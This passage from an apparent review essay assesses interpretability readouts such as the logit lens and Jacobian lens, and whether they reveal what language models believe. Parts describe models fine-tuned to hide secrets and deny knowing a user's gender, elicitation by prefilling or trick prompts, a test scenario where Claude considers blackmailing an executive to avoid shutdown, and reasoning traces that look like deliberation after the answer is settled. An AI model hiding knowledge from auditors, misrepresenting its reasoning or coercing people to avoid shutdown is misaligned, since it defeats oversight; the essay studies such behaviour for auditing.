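If the researchers had scored only A and B, the same layers would have produced an accuracy that seemed to show the model judging each article. The paper's restricted and full-vocabulary measures agree closely, but the paper compares them only at the final layer, where the model is about to output a letter anyway, so their agreement can't show that a restricted score means much at layer 15.

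The same study found no early right answer on the articles that fooled the models. These were fake stories rewritten in the style of reputable newspapers and real ones rewritten in the style of tabloids. On one dataset, the most damaging set of rewrites cut Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 86.9 to 37.1 percent. Averaged over the four sets, accuracy rose at the layers where the answer letters first appeared but stalled at or below chance, while confidence stayed near 95 percent.

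### "Dog" and "cat"

Restricted scoring matters most for a striking result in *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026). Liu gave models eight examples, all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog, such as "barks, fetches sticks". In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens at layers 9 to 11 scored "dog" above "cat" on nearly 100 percent of these items. By layer 14, it did so on none of them. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overwrites it.

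The score covers only descriptions of dogs, so a lens that preferred "dog" on every input would also get 100 percent. This could have happened here, since the logit lens showed such a preference on GLM-5.2 in the test with pictures of dogs and cats. A fixed preference for "dog" would produce nearly 100 percent both in this condition and in a second one with balanced labels, which is what Liu found. The second condition therefore doesn't control for this bias, although Liu argues that it does because it uses the same lens and the same words. With balanced labels, accuracy then fell to 49 percent, although nothing in that prompt was misleading. An override would be a strange explanation for that fall, but a biased lens in the middle layers would easily explain it. Reading the same layers on descriptions of cats would settle the question.

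Liu also copied attention outputs from the balanced prompt into the misleading one. Doing this at five layers of Llama restored 89 percent of the lost probability of "dog", and doing it at three layers of Pythia-1B restored 98 percent. These experiments show where the examples have their effect. They can't show that the misled run contained the right answer, because the copied outputs bring it in from the balanced run. Removing the heads that favoured "cat" in Pythia did not restore the right answer, and it also lowered accuracy with balanced labels. Liu attributes the failure to backup pathways, which is plausible given what others have found about self-repair, but the result still lacks the support that Halawi and colleagues got from removing five heads.

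### Models with a secret word

A readout is easier to judge when the experimenters know what the model is hiding. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each copy gives hints about one secret word, such as "smile", but never says it, even if the user guesses correctly. The word appears in neither the prompts nor the training conversations, so the model must infer it from the hints it learns to give.

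To recover the word, the researchers averaged each token's logit-lens probability at layer 32 over the model's whole response. They excluded words that the model had written and took the highest-ranking token that remained. They made ten attempts per model with each method:

| Method | Attempts that succeeded | Models with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 2.4% | 17.5% |
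| Logit lens, one guess | 16.5% | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 35% | 75% |
| Starting the model's reply with a phrase like "My secret word is", after three turns of play | 57.5% | 70% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 54.5% | 95% |

None of the three alternative explanations accounts for these successes. The prompt doesn't mislead the model, and the candidates are nearly the whole vocabulary. The researchers chose layer 32 because it often revealed the word, which may have raised the scores somewhat, but picking the best of a few dozen layers can't turn random guesses among many thousands of tokens into a 16.5 percent success rate. This is good evidence for recovery, and since the model needs the word to produce sensible hints, it is probably also using the word.

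The result is much weaker evidence that the lens is useful for finding secrets. Another language model that read only the hints was right more than three times as often per attempt as the lens with one guess. The 75 percent figure is also based on up to 50 guesses for each model, five on each of ten responses.

Later the same year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, found that the training method can exaggerate the lens's success. Fine-tuning a model only on the game can bias its activations towards the secret regardless of what it is doing. In an earlier draft of the paper, this had made the methods that read internal states "unrealistically effective" on the secret-word models, so the researchers mixed at least ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data. The first set of models was trained only on the game, so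 its figures in the table may be too high for the same reason.

In the follow-up, a small language model guessed the secret with or without the readout, which for the secret-word models was the top 100 tokens. On ordinary prompts, where the models gave hints, the readout raised the guesser's success rate. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues took readouts in the same way from the original Gemma, before fine-tuning, and these didn't help. The control matters because hints about a smile might bring up "smile" in any model that reads them.

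When the model was told outright to reveal the secret word, nearly every method failed, including the lens. The researchers' explanation is that a model can refuse without retrieving the secret, so its states during a refusal often don't represent it. An auditor who read only those states could wrongly conclude that there was no secret.

They also trained one model to follow a coded instruction and another to act on the user's gender while denying that it knew the gender. Starting either model's reply for it revealed the secret more than 90 percent of the time, and the lens did worse. Success depends heavily on the opening words, though. In preliminary tests on the model that hid the user's gender, ten different openings succeeded between 45 and 88 percent of the time, where random guessing would succeed about half the time.

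Other methods have since outperformed the lens on these models. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to answer questions about another model's internal states. These trained models beat every interpretability method they were compared with on all three kinds of secret. Like a tuned lens, a trained reader may infer some of what it reports, but here the experimenters can check its answer. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks at how fine-tuning changed a model's logits. For the model whose secret was "smile", it found "selfies" and "photographers", so training a model to avoid one word can leave related words detectable.

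### Which controls separate the explanations

A researcher can rule out layer selection by fixing the layer in advance or choosing it on separate data. They should also report where the labels rank in the whole vocabulary, and test the model on items where each label in turn is correct, to rule out an effect of restricted candidates. Removing the components that appear to cause the error then shows whether they do. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, the study of miscounted letters, takes two readouts per layer, one before attention and one before the multilayer perceptron, which helps identify which part of a layer to remove.

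A result could pass all of these tests and still leave open whether the model overrode an answer or hadn't yet used the misleading context. Copying whole states between prompts would help to decide. For example, an experimenter could copy GPT-J's layer 13 state at the answer position from a run with false examples into a run with correct ones. If the output doesn't change, the state did not yet contain information from the false labels that affects the answer. If the output becomes wrong, the state already contained that information, and a readout that still favoured the right answer at that point would be much better evidence of an override.

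Liu's results hint at the second outcome. The five Llama layers where copying attention outputs restored "dog" include 7, 9 and 10, so the labels seem to influence the answer position before or while the lens favours "dog". That would count against the late-context explanation, unless the preference for "dog" is an artefact of the lens.

### Contrasting layers to improve answers

Stopping at an early layer helps if the late layers add the error. DoLa, a decoding method from 2023, relies on the opposite assumption, that factual knowledge emerges in the late layers. It subtracts an early layer's log-probabilities from the final layer's, which favours the tokens whose log-probability rose most between the two.

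Dividing the output probabilities by an early layer's could make the model's answers less accurate on the false-example prompts. Suppose an early layer gives the right label 60 percent and the wrong one 40, and the output gives them 45 and 55. The ratios are 0.75 and 1.375, so after rescaling, the wrong label has 65 percent instead of 55. The same calculation would help on a question where the late layers retrieve the right fact.

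DoLa reported better factual accuracy on first-generation LLaMA models. Those results are too old to show whether the method helps current models, which differ in training and architecture. A gain on one kind of question also wouldn't carry over to another, since the method doesn't distinguish a token that rose because the late layers retrieved a fact from one that rose because they copied a mistake from the prompt.

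## What single-token readouts cannot name

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens all end by multiplying a vector by the unembedding matrix, so their only output is a score for each vocabulary token. If a state contains something that has no token of its own, some token still ranks first, and it may be a piece of the right word, a related word or an unrelated one.

### Fragments

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a test scenario in which Claude learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down. The Jacobian lens shows the idea of blackmail only as the fragments "black" and "ext". On a question whose intermediate concept is photosynthesis, its closest readout is "phot". Someone who knows the scenario can complete these words, but "black" may also mean the colour. The lens direction for "black" averages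 over every context in which the model might produce that token, whatever follows it.

Word fragments are also poor targets for interventions. Claude answers "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, and swapping the directions for "tch" (from "Tchaikovsky") and "beeth" (from "Beethoven") doesn't change the answer to "German". On 126 questions whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long, the Jacobian lens found single-token concepts well, but its success fell sharply as the concepts got longer. Averaging the scores of a word's tokens didn't help.

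Single-token readouts also cannot name a number that spans several tokens. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda notes that many models split numbers into separate digits. Such a model may well have a direction for twenty-two, but W_U has no row for it.

### Words without connections

A readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" could both produce "dog", "cat" and "chase", although the model needs to represent which animal did the chasing.

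A word in the readout may also stand for a category it belongs to. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude lists of 80 words and took a readout at each comma, counting a word as present if it reached the top 25 at any of the middle layers. After just the word "shark", the readout contained "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". When all the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole list was present within the first few items, including words Claude had not read yet. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any comma. The researchers conclude that Claude represents the category through the words that belong to it. "Whale" in a readout may therefore mean that the text mentions a whale, or only that it is about sea animals.

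### Content that no word expresses

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) measured how closely a state lines up with the rows of the unembedding in general, compared with how closely those rows line up with one another, in *Do Llamas Work in English?*. In the largest Llama 2 model, which has 80 layers, the value stayed around 20 percent until layer 70 and then rose to about 30 percent. Most of a middle-layer state therefore has little effect on any token's score. Later layers may still need that part, for example to direct attention or carry out a calculation.

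This content can be recovered from the full set of logits. The rows of W_U in that model span the whole space of states, so someone with all 32,000 logits could reconstruct the normalized state exactly. Looking at only the top ten loses content that is spread thinly over thousands of scores, because it doesn't move any single word to the top.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that trained linear classifiers could extract arithmetic results from the states between layers 24 and 29. The logit lens's accuracy stayed low in those layers and caught up from layer 30. The paper takes this as proof that the representation is not aligned with the vocabulary in the earlier layers. That is probably right, though a trained classifier can compute part of the result itself, and a Jacobian lens might have found the same results by correcting for a change of coordinates.

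A model can use a concept without it appearing in the readout, even when the concept has its own token. Claude continued one passage with the adjective "unacceptable", as the grammar required, but "adjective" was nowhere in the Jacobian lens's readout. When the researchers asked Claude which part of speech would come next, adjective-related words appeared at three positions in the same passage. Similarly, Claude tracked line lengths without any number appearing in the readout.

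Seeing a concept in a readout can be much stronger evidence than not seeing it. Suppose a lens shows a concept in 60 percent of the cases where the model uses it and in 1 percent of the cases where it doesn't. Starting from even odds, seeing the concept raises the probability that the model is using it to 98 percent, while not seeing it lowers the probability only to 29 percent. If the concept has no single token and the lens shows it in only 5 percent of the cases where the model uses it, not seeing it lowers the probability only to 49 percent.

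### "What does this mean" in Qwen

Which concepts have a token depends on how the developers built the vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases as single tokens, and Nanda, Blank and Bhatia found four of them in the Jacobian lens on ambiguous text, including 什么意思 ("what meaning"), 是什么意思 ("what does it mean") and 这句话 ("this sentence"). When the text was "the drummer boy marched in line," and a line break, these tokens appeared first, followed by "song" or "poem". When extra text made the genre clear, they were much less prevalent and the genre appeared earlier. They also appeared on crossword clues, wordplay and gibberish, but much less often on Wikipedia articles.

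The team tested whether the model uses these directions by subtracting them from its states. In an example chosen to illustrate the effect, Qwen normally explains the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but the altered model praised the egg's nutritional value. Across 50 runs on each of six prompts, subtraction reduced recognition of puns, rhymes and wordplay. But removing the directions without pushing the state the opposite way had little effect, and the review calls the results preliminary. The tokens could be a sign of confusion rather than part of how the model resolves it.

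Nanda suspects that models with English vocabularies also represent the idea "what does this mean". If a vocabulary splits that phrase into four tokens, a lens could at best show "what" or "mean", which few people would notice in a list.

### Do multilingual models think in English?

The best-known dispute over what a readout's words mean is about the English words that appear when a model translates between other languages. Wendler and colleagues gave Llama 2 prompts such as a list of French words with their Chinese translations, ending with "fleur" and a blank for its translation. They chose answers that were single tokens in both Chinese and English, because many tokens occur in several languages ("an" is common in English, French and German). Through the first half of the layers, the logit lens gave almost no probability to the answer in either language. Then the probability of the English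 "flower" rose sharply, and the Chinese 花 overtook it only near the final layer.

To explain this result, Wendler and colleagues proposed that the middle layers work with concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words, because about 90 percent of the training text was English. Many people have instead taken the result to mean that the model thinks in English and translates at the last moment. Wendler and colleagues also noticed an effect of the vocabulary. When the task was only to repeat a word, the detour through English was weaker for Chinese, where every test word was a single token, than for Russian, where 13 percent were. English may come first in a readout partly because many English words are single tokens.

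Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) defend the stronger view in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* They had four models write sentences in other languages and checked whether the logit lens showed each word's English equivalent before the model produced the word. In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared first for 41 percent of words in Aya-23-35B, whose training covered 23 languages, and for 71 percent in Gemma-2-27B, the least multilingual of the four. Nouns and verbs usually appeared in English first, while words such as "the" seldom did in Aya and Llama.

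They also steered the models towards a topic by adding a vector calculated from sentences about it. Vectors from English sentences worked better than vectors from the output language, even when the output was French or Mandarin. This evidence doesn't depend on a readout, so it is harder to explain as an artefact of the unembedding. But a model trained mostly on English may represent English sentences more distinctly, which would make their average a cleaner estimate of a concept the languages share.

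Training data affects which languages appear in the readouts. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) found that with Chinese input, the readouts from LLaMA2's middle-to-upper layers were mostly in English, while those from BLOOM, a model built to be multilingual, were in a mixture of languages.

### Swapping "big" for "long"

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" along with 大 and the word "Chinese". When they swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer became 长 ("long"). They describe the model as thinking in English "in some sense" and separately representing which language to answer in.

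Nanda offers a rival explanation for the English words. The vectors for "big" and 大 probably point in similar directions and differ mainly by a component for the language. If English vectors are also somewhat longer, their scores vary more, so English words will appear more often among the highest scores.

A small example shows that this could account for the readout and the swap together. Give each state four coordinates, for "large", "long", "English" and "Chinese", and give the tokens these vectors:

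| Token | Large | Long | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| big | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| long | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 大 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 长 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The state (4, 0, 0, 0) contains the concept of largeness but no language component. It gives "big" a score of 4.8 and 大 a score of 4, so the readout is in English. Swapping "big" and "long" turns the state into (0, 4, 0, 0). The English components cancel because the swap adds as much of one English word as it removes of the other. If later layers then add 4 units of "Chinese", 长 scores 6 and "long" scores 4.8, so the model answers with the new concept in Chinese.

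The swap is good evidence that, on this prompt, Claude uses something that lies along the English words' directions. It counts against "big" being only a by-product of the unembedding, and against Claude reaching the Chinese answer by a route that shares nothing with English. But it can't show whether Claude is using an English word or a concept that Chinese and English share.

Repeating the swap with the directions for 大 and 长 would help test whether a model relies on English. The swap would work exactly as well in the example, but should have less effect if the model relied on English. The test would have to use layers before the answer forms, since 大 is itself the answer. Nanda's team used the Chinese word as a baseline in its replication on Qwen. Overall, Nanda thinks that Claude seems to represent things in English by default and that Chinese models probably use a mixture.

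Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, separated language from content by copying states between runs. They found sentences that Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, translates well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the state at the prompt's last token from the good run into the bad one. When the good run translated into English, copying its state at layer 16 was enough to switch most outputs to English. A state from an unrelated sentence or an average over many sentences worked just as well. The sentence's content began to matter at layer 17, and copying did not switch outputs to a specific language other than English until layer 24. The order was the same in two larger models.

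In the good runs of the first comparison, the model had been asked for English, so the switch at layer 16 could reflect that request rather than a default. The switch happens at a later layer for other languages, which suggests that English is special. In either case, the signal is identical for every sentence, so it is not a thought in English. These results are more consistent with a model that stores the concept and the output language separately than with one that writes an English answer and then translates it.

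### The lens's own language

Later work weakens the case for using a Jacobian lens to infer which language a model is computing in. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares a Jacobian lens calculated from English text with one calculated from Chinese text, applying both to the same states. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the United Kingdom, at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave 伦敦 (London).

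In Ministral-3-8B, two lenses calculated from text in different languages disagreed about the top token on 64 to 100 percent of prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses calculated from different texts in the same language disagreed on only 1 to 10 percent. Lenses calculated from English and German text also disagreed often on Qwen. The lens used on Claude was calculated from text resembling Claude's training data, which is presumably mostly English, so the choice of text may partly explain the rank of "big".

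Using the logit lens doesn't involve choosing any such text, so this objection doesn't apply to the results on Llama 2. Nanda's objection still applies, because those results depend on the rows of W_U.

### Explaining scores by shared features

Because a concept can appear as "London" or 伦敦, He and colleagues compare readouts by what different tokens have in common. They train a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding. It approximates the row for each token v as a combination of a limited number of shared directions d_i, called features:

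w_v = μ + Σ z_(v,i) d_i + r_v

Here μ is the average row, z_(v,i) is the amount of feature i in the row, and r_v is whatever the approximation misses. If x is the vector that a lens passes to the unembedding, the token's score splits in the same way:

w_v · x = μ · x + Σ z_(v,i) (d_i · x) + r_v · x

In the London example, the same feature contributes most to both lenses' top tokens. When the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens, the same feature contributed most to both in 44 percent of cases on Qwen and about 60 percent on Ministral. The two tokens are therefore often different names for a shared concept, but in many cases the largest feature differs too.

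The method also helps when one token has several meanings. "Bug" has a single row in W_U, whether it means an insect or a software fault, but different features contribute to its score in the two contexts. Using eight features per meaning, the method identified the intended sense of ambiguous words with 80 to 92 percent accuracy on three models, compared with about 41 percent when the labels were shuffled.

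The approximation is imperfect. Across six models, the features reproduced 72 to 81 percent of score differences with the right sign and an error below half the true value. When the researchers replaced the whole unembedding of one small Gemma 4 model with its approximation, the top token stayed the same for only 33 percent of states. More fundamentally, because the features come from the rows of W_U, they can be used to group and divide tokens but can't be used to name a concept that no token's row contains.

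### Adding words and phrases

The template lens of Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues adds whole words. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude writes short passages that stop just before the word would naturally appear. The researchers average the model's states at the ends of these passages to get μ_w(ℓ), the typical state at layer ℓ when the model is about to say word w. The template is

t_w(ℓ) = (Σ_ℓ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w(ℓ) − μ(ℓ))

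Subtracting the overall average μ(ℓ) removes what all the passages share. Multiplying by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ_ℓ gives less weight to directions that vary a lot regardless of the word. The small constant λ keeps the inverse stable. A state's score for a word is the dot product of the state with that word's template.

This lens shows "blackmail" where the Jacobian lens shows "black", and swapping the templates for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changes "Russian" to "German". It finds concepts of one to four tokens about equally well. But a template comes from contexts where a word is likely, not from the effect of changing the state, so this lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes gives the final answer instead of the intermediate concept. Some irrelevant words also rank highly on many texts, and the researchers filter them out by hand. When the model's next word was in the vocabulary,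 the last layer's templates ranked it in the top ten only 67 percent of the time.

The oracle lens produces phrases that nobody has listed in advance. The researchers first train a model to turn any phrase into an approximate template. They then freeze that model and use reinforcement learning to train a second one, the oracle, to propose phrases whose templates add up as closely as possible to a given state. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the oracle's phrases explained 31 percent of the variance in states after rescaling by the covariance.

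Phrases can show some of the connections that a word list leaves out. In the blackmail scenario, the oracle produced "blackmail him by revealing". On a piece of faulty code, it produced "TypeError: dictionary changed", the error that the bug would cause, although the model's continuations at that point contained only the next line of code. These are selected examples, and the oracle can include a phrase because some of its words match part of a state, even if the others are wrong. The phrases also leave more than two thirds of the variance unexplained, so the absence of a subject from them is only weak evidence that it is absent from the state.

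### Decoders that write free text

Other methods let a language model describe a state in its own words. Patchscopes (2024) inserts the state into a separate prompt and lets the model continue. The activation oracles, which beat the logit lens on the secret-word models, answer questions about a state. In a natural-language autoencoder, one model describes the state and a second tries to reconstruct it from the description.

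Methods that describe a state in phrases or sentences can express relations and long names that a token list can't, but they can also invent content. A language model that receives a vague signal about medicine can write a fluent sentence about a nurse. Training one model to describe the state and a second to reconstruct it from the description doesn't necessarily prevent this. If the first model writes "nurse" whenever a state concerns medicine, the second can learn to treat "nurse" as a code for medicine, and the reconstruction will be good even though the state contains nothing about a nurse. The oracle lens reduces this risk by freezing the model that interprets the phrases before the oracle is trained.

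An error is usually easier to spot in a token list, where the wrong word looks out of place, than in a decoder's description, which may fit the scenario perfectly even if it is invented. One check is to give the decoder states from two prompts that differ only in the reported detail. If only one prompt includes a nurse but both descriptions mention one, that detail came from the decoder.

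## When a readout would count as evidence of belief

Even a decoder that described every state correctly would not by itself show what the model believes. When a model reads the false sentence "Paris is the capital of Italy", its state can contain "Paris", "capital" and "Italy", but those words alone don't show whether the model treats the sentence as true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Such a representation would mark a claim as true or false, or as more or less likely, and would help determine what the model writes.

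An early readout ranks words, which aren't true or false, so a researcher has to turn the ranking into a score for a claim before applying the conditions. One way is to give the model a statement, ask whether it is true, and compare the logits of "True" and "False" at some layer.

### Accuracy

A representation meets the accuracy condition if its decoded values are mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. "Paris is the capital of France" is a suitable test item, but "Humans have free will" isn't, because nobody can score the answer as right or wrong. Lens studies have tested this condition more than coherence or uniformity. Halawi and colleagues, for example, measured accuracy at every layer.

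Accuracy alone can't show that a readout measures belief, because other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth on any list of settled facts. Herrmann and Levinstein found an example in earlier work on a trained classifier that seemed to detect a model's beliefs from its internal states. The classifier was over 80 percent accurate on common facts, but its dataset contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent.

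### Negation and paraphrase

To be coherent, a model that strongly believes a claim must also disbelieve its negation. Equivalent wordings, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", should get the same score. The method should also work on combined claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". A researcher can test coherence without knowing the right answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model can't be confident both that it is even and that it is odd.

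Negation is especially useful for early readouts because it separates truth from mere association. Suppose a readout gives each statement below a positive score for "True" or a negative one for "False". The columns give the sign to expect if the score depends only on truth, only on how strongly the two place names go together, or only on a fixed preference for the word "True":

| Statement | Truth | Association | Fixed preference |
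|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | + | + | + |
| Paris is not in France | − | + | + |
| Paris is in Japan | − | − | + |
| Paris is not in Japan | + | − | + |

Truth and association give the same signs on the two statements without "not" and opposite signs on the two negated ones, so a readout that only measures association gets the negated ones wrong. Subtracting the average score over all four statements removes a preference that is the same for all of them, but it doesn't remove an association.

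Lens studies have largely not tested negation. The nearest thing to a paraphrase test is the fake-news study, which rewrote articles in a different style without changing whether the stories were true. The rewrites led to errors in both the upper-layer readouts and the output. What those readouts measured therefore depended heavily on style, which counts against calling it a belief about whether the story was true.

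However, a readout can fail a test for reasons other than what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein cite evidence that classifiers have to read later layers when sentences have more logical structure. A middle layer might therefore contain "Paris" and "France" before the word "not" has taken effect. A readout that failed the negation test at layer 15 and passed it at layer 25 would show when the model processes the negation, not that the model had first believed a contradiction. Paraphrases can also change the answer's tokens. A lens scores "NYC" and "New York City" separately, even though they name the same place.

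### Uniformity and use

Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens meet part of this condition by design, because they apply the same calculation to every subject, but their results vary by subject. In the swap experiments on Claude, for example, the lens directions for countries worked far better than those for numbers.

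Herrmann and Levinstein also report weak evidence against uniformity. In trained classifiers, the direction that separates true from false seems to differ between positive and negated statements about cities. They treat uniformity as a practical requirement that better tools could meet. A method that selected the right layer to read for each kind of sentence would count as uniform.

The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation as an agent relies on a belief. In their example, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella instead of a newspaper. A researcher then shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using that representation.

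Swap interventions are the best evidence that early readouts meet this condition, but they exchange concepts, such as "spider" and "ant", rather than assessments of a claim. Swapping "France" for "China" comes closer to testing belief because it changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, as a changed belief about which country was in question would. A more direct test would keep the concepts the same and reverse only whether the model takes a claim about them to be true. The expected effect would still depend on the model's aims. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that a true belief helps both a model that is trying to inform and one that is trying to deceive, but the two would write different things.

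### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation. According to interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. An obvious objection is that even a thermometer might then count as having beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's reply that the interpretation counts only if it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

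On this view, a layer can't have beliefs because it doesn't act. The truncated network that the logit lens describes does produce outputs, and these might be coherent enough to interpret as beliefs, but they would be the truncated network's beliefs rather than the full model's.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the interpretationist idea into an experiment. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision, or offered a bet whose odds implied a particular threshold. The researchers then assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision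 j, they used the formula

logit Pr(yes) = α_j + β_j · logit(z)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and α_j and β_j are fitted once for each type of question. With α = 0 and β = 2, a belief of 0.8 gives a 94 percent chance of "yes". The restriction to a simple formula matters because, with no limit on how z relates to the answers, one number could encode any pattern of behaviour.

For the most capable models, a z estimated from some of the answers predicted the others well. If two cases had different answers, the prediction put them in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of the time. Letting z have two dimensions didn't help. Weaker models were much less predictable. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures lying by comparing what a model says with what it believes, similarly found that larger models more often gave consistent answers to related questions.

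These results weaken one of Herrmann and Levinstein's reasons for looking inside the model. They argued in 2024 that behaviour offered too little evidence, partly because nobody can pay a language model for honest bets. Smolin and Wilder offered bets with no real payment and still found a consistent pattern.

A readout can fail to show a belief attributed in this way. An interpretationist might say that Claude has a belief about line length because it breaks its lines at the right width, yet no number appears in the readout. But a readout could also be evidence for such a belief, much as a brain scan could be for a person's. A researcher could estimate z from a model's answers, check whether the readout at some layer varies with z across cases, and then edit the state to see whether all 16 answers shift as a change in z predicts. The readout would have to come from the same run, because Smolin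 and Wilder found that a model's estimated beliefs change as it reasons.

### Knowledge as ranking

On the usual view, someone who knows a fact believes it, is right, and isn't right merely by luck. If a model treated Lyon as the capital of France however the question was phrased, that would be evidence of a belief but not of knowledge.

Machine-learning papers often define knowledge without mentioning belief. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define it as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one:

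K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

The definition then averages K over paraphrases of the question. K depends on the method that scores the answers, so the researchers can use it to compare what a model expresses with what its states contain. They tested three external scores, which use only output probabilities: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked. The internal score comes from a linear classifier, which they trained to tell correct answers from incorrect ones using the model's state after it has read both question and answer.

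They applied these scores to about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it was missing. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B was usually misled:

| Candidate | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Trained classifier |
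|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The classifier beat the best external score for all three models on all four kinds of question, with an average relative gain of 40 percent (equivalent to a rise in K from 0.5 to 0.7). The gap was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama 3 8B, which was comparatively good at recognizing correct answers when asked. In 9 percent of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues describe these as answers that the model knows perfectly but fails to generate.

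"Knows" is a strong word for this. In the Volvo example, K is 1 even though the classifier gives its best candidate less than a 50 percent chance of being correct, so if it had to label each candidate right or wrong, it would reject all six. The experiment also used only one phrasing of each question, although the definition calls for paraphrases, and it didn't check related facts, such as whether a model that names Paris as France's capital also places Paris in France. It therefore tests accuracy but not coherence, and it doesn't test use because the researchers didn't alter the model's internal states. When the model never produces the answer, whatever the classifier detects evidently isn't enough to guide what the model writes.

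The size of the gap also depends on which scores are compared. The definition of hidden knowledge requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, but the study tested only three external scores. The gap might narrow with a better way of asking the model or widen with a better classifier.

### What a trained scorer adds

Gekhman and colleagues trained their classifier on labelled answers, so it could learn cues that correlate with correctness. In the Volvo example, a scorer that favoured answers sharing a word with the question would also get all eight pairs right. To reduce this risk, the researchers kept the test facts out of the training data. They also trained on questions the model could answer, so that the classifier would learn to separate right answers from wrong ones rather than easy questions from hard ones. Comparing answers to the same question also cancels any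 effect that depends on the question alone. The classifier did better on questions about authors too, where shared words would rarely help.

A logit-lens readout isn't trained on labels, and it shows which tokens score highest when the unembedding is applied to the state, without being given a candidate answer. If the lens had shown "BMW" for the Volvo question, it would have matched Gemma's most likely answer but been wrong about the bus. The classifier reads the state after the model has processed a proposed answer, so its success is closer to recognizing a name than to recalling one. The classifier can also score "Volvo Buses" as a whole, which a single-token readout can't.

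If the classifier succeeds, information about whether a proposed answer is correct can be extracted from the state, though it is unclear how much the training contributed. If the lens ranks the right answer first on many questions, the answer was available before anyone proposed it. Neither result shows that the model takes the answer to be true.

### Agreement between readouts

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, use the logit lens as a measure of belief to test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. They split the reasoning of nine models into steps and read the lens's probability for the correct answer's token after each step. They treat the model as committed to the answer when this probability is above 0.3. They compare this with whether the answer has appeared in the text yet, and the two match on 61.9 percent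 of steps. In 58 percent of the mismatches, the probability hardly changes from one step to the next. They call these steps "confabulated" and conclude that models often settle on an answer and then keep writing text that looks like deliberation.

To validate the lens, Li and colleagues compared it with Patchscopes, which inserts the state into another prompt. The two agreed on 75.6 percent of steps at middle depth, and on the rest only Patchscopes found the answer. The researchers take this as a sign that the lens is conservative. But a lens that never found the answer would produce the same figures if Patchscopes found it on 24.4 percent of steps. This is plausible at middle depth, because the paper also reports that the answer's probability often rises sharply only near the final layers.

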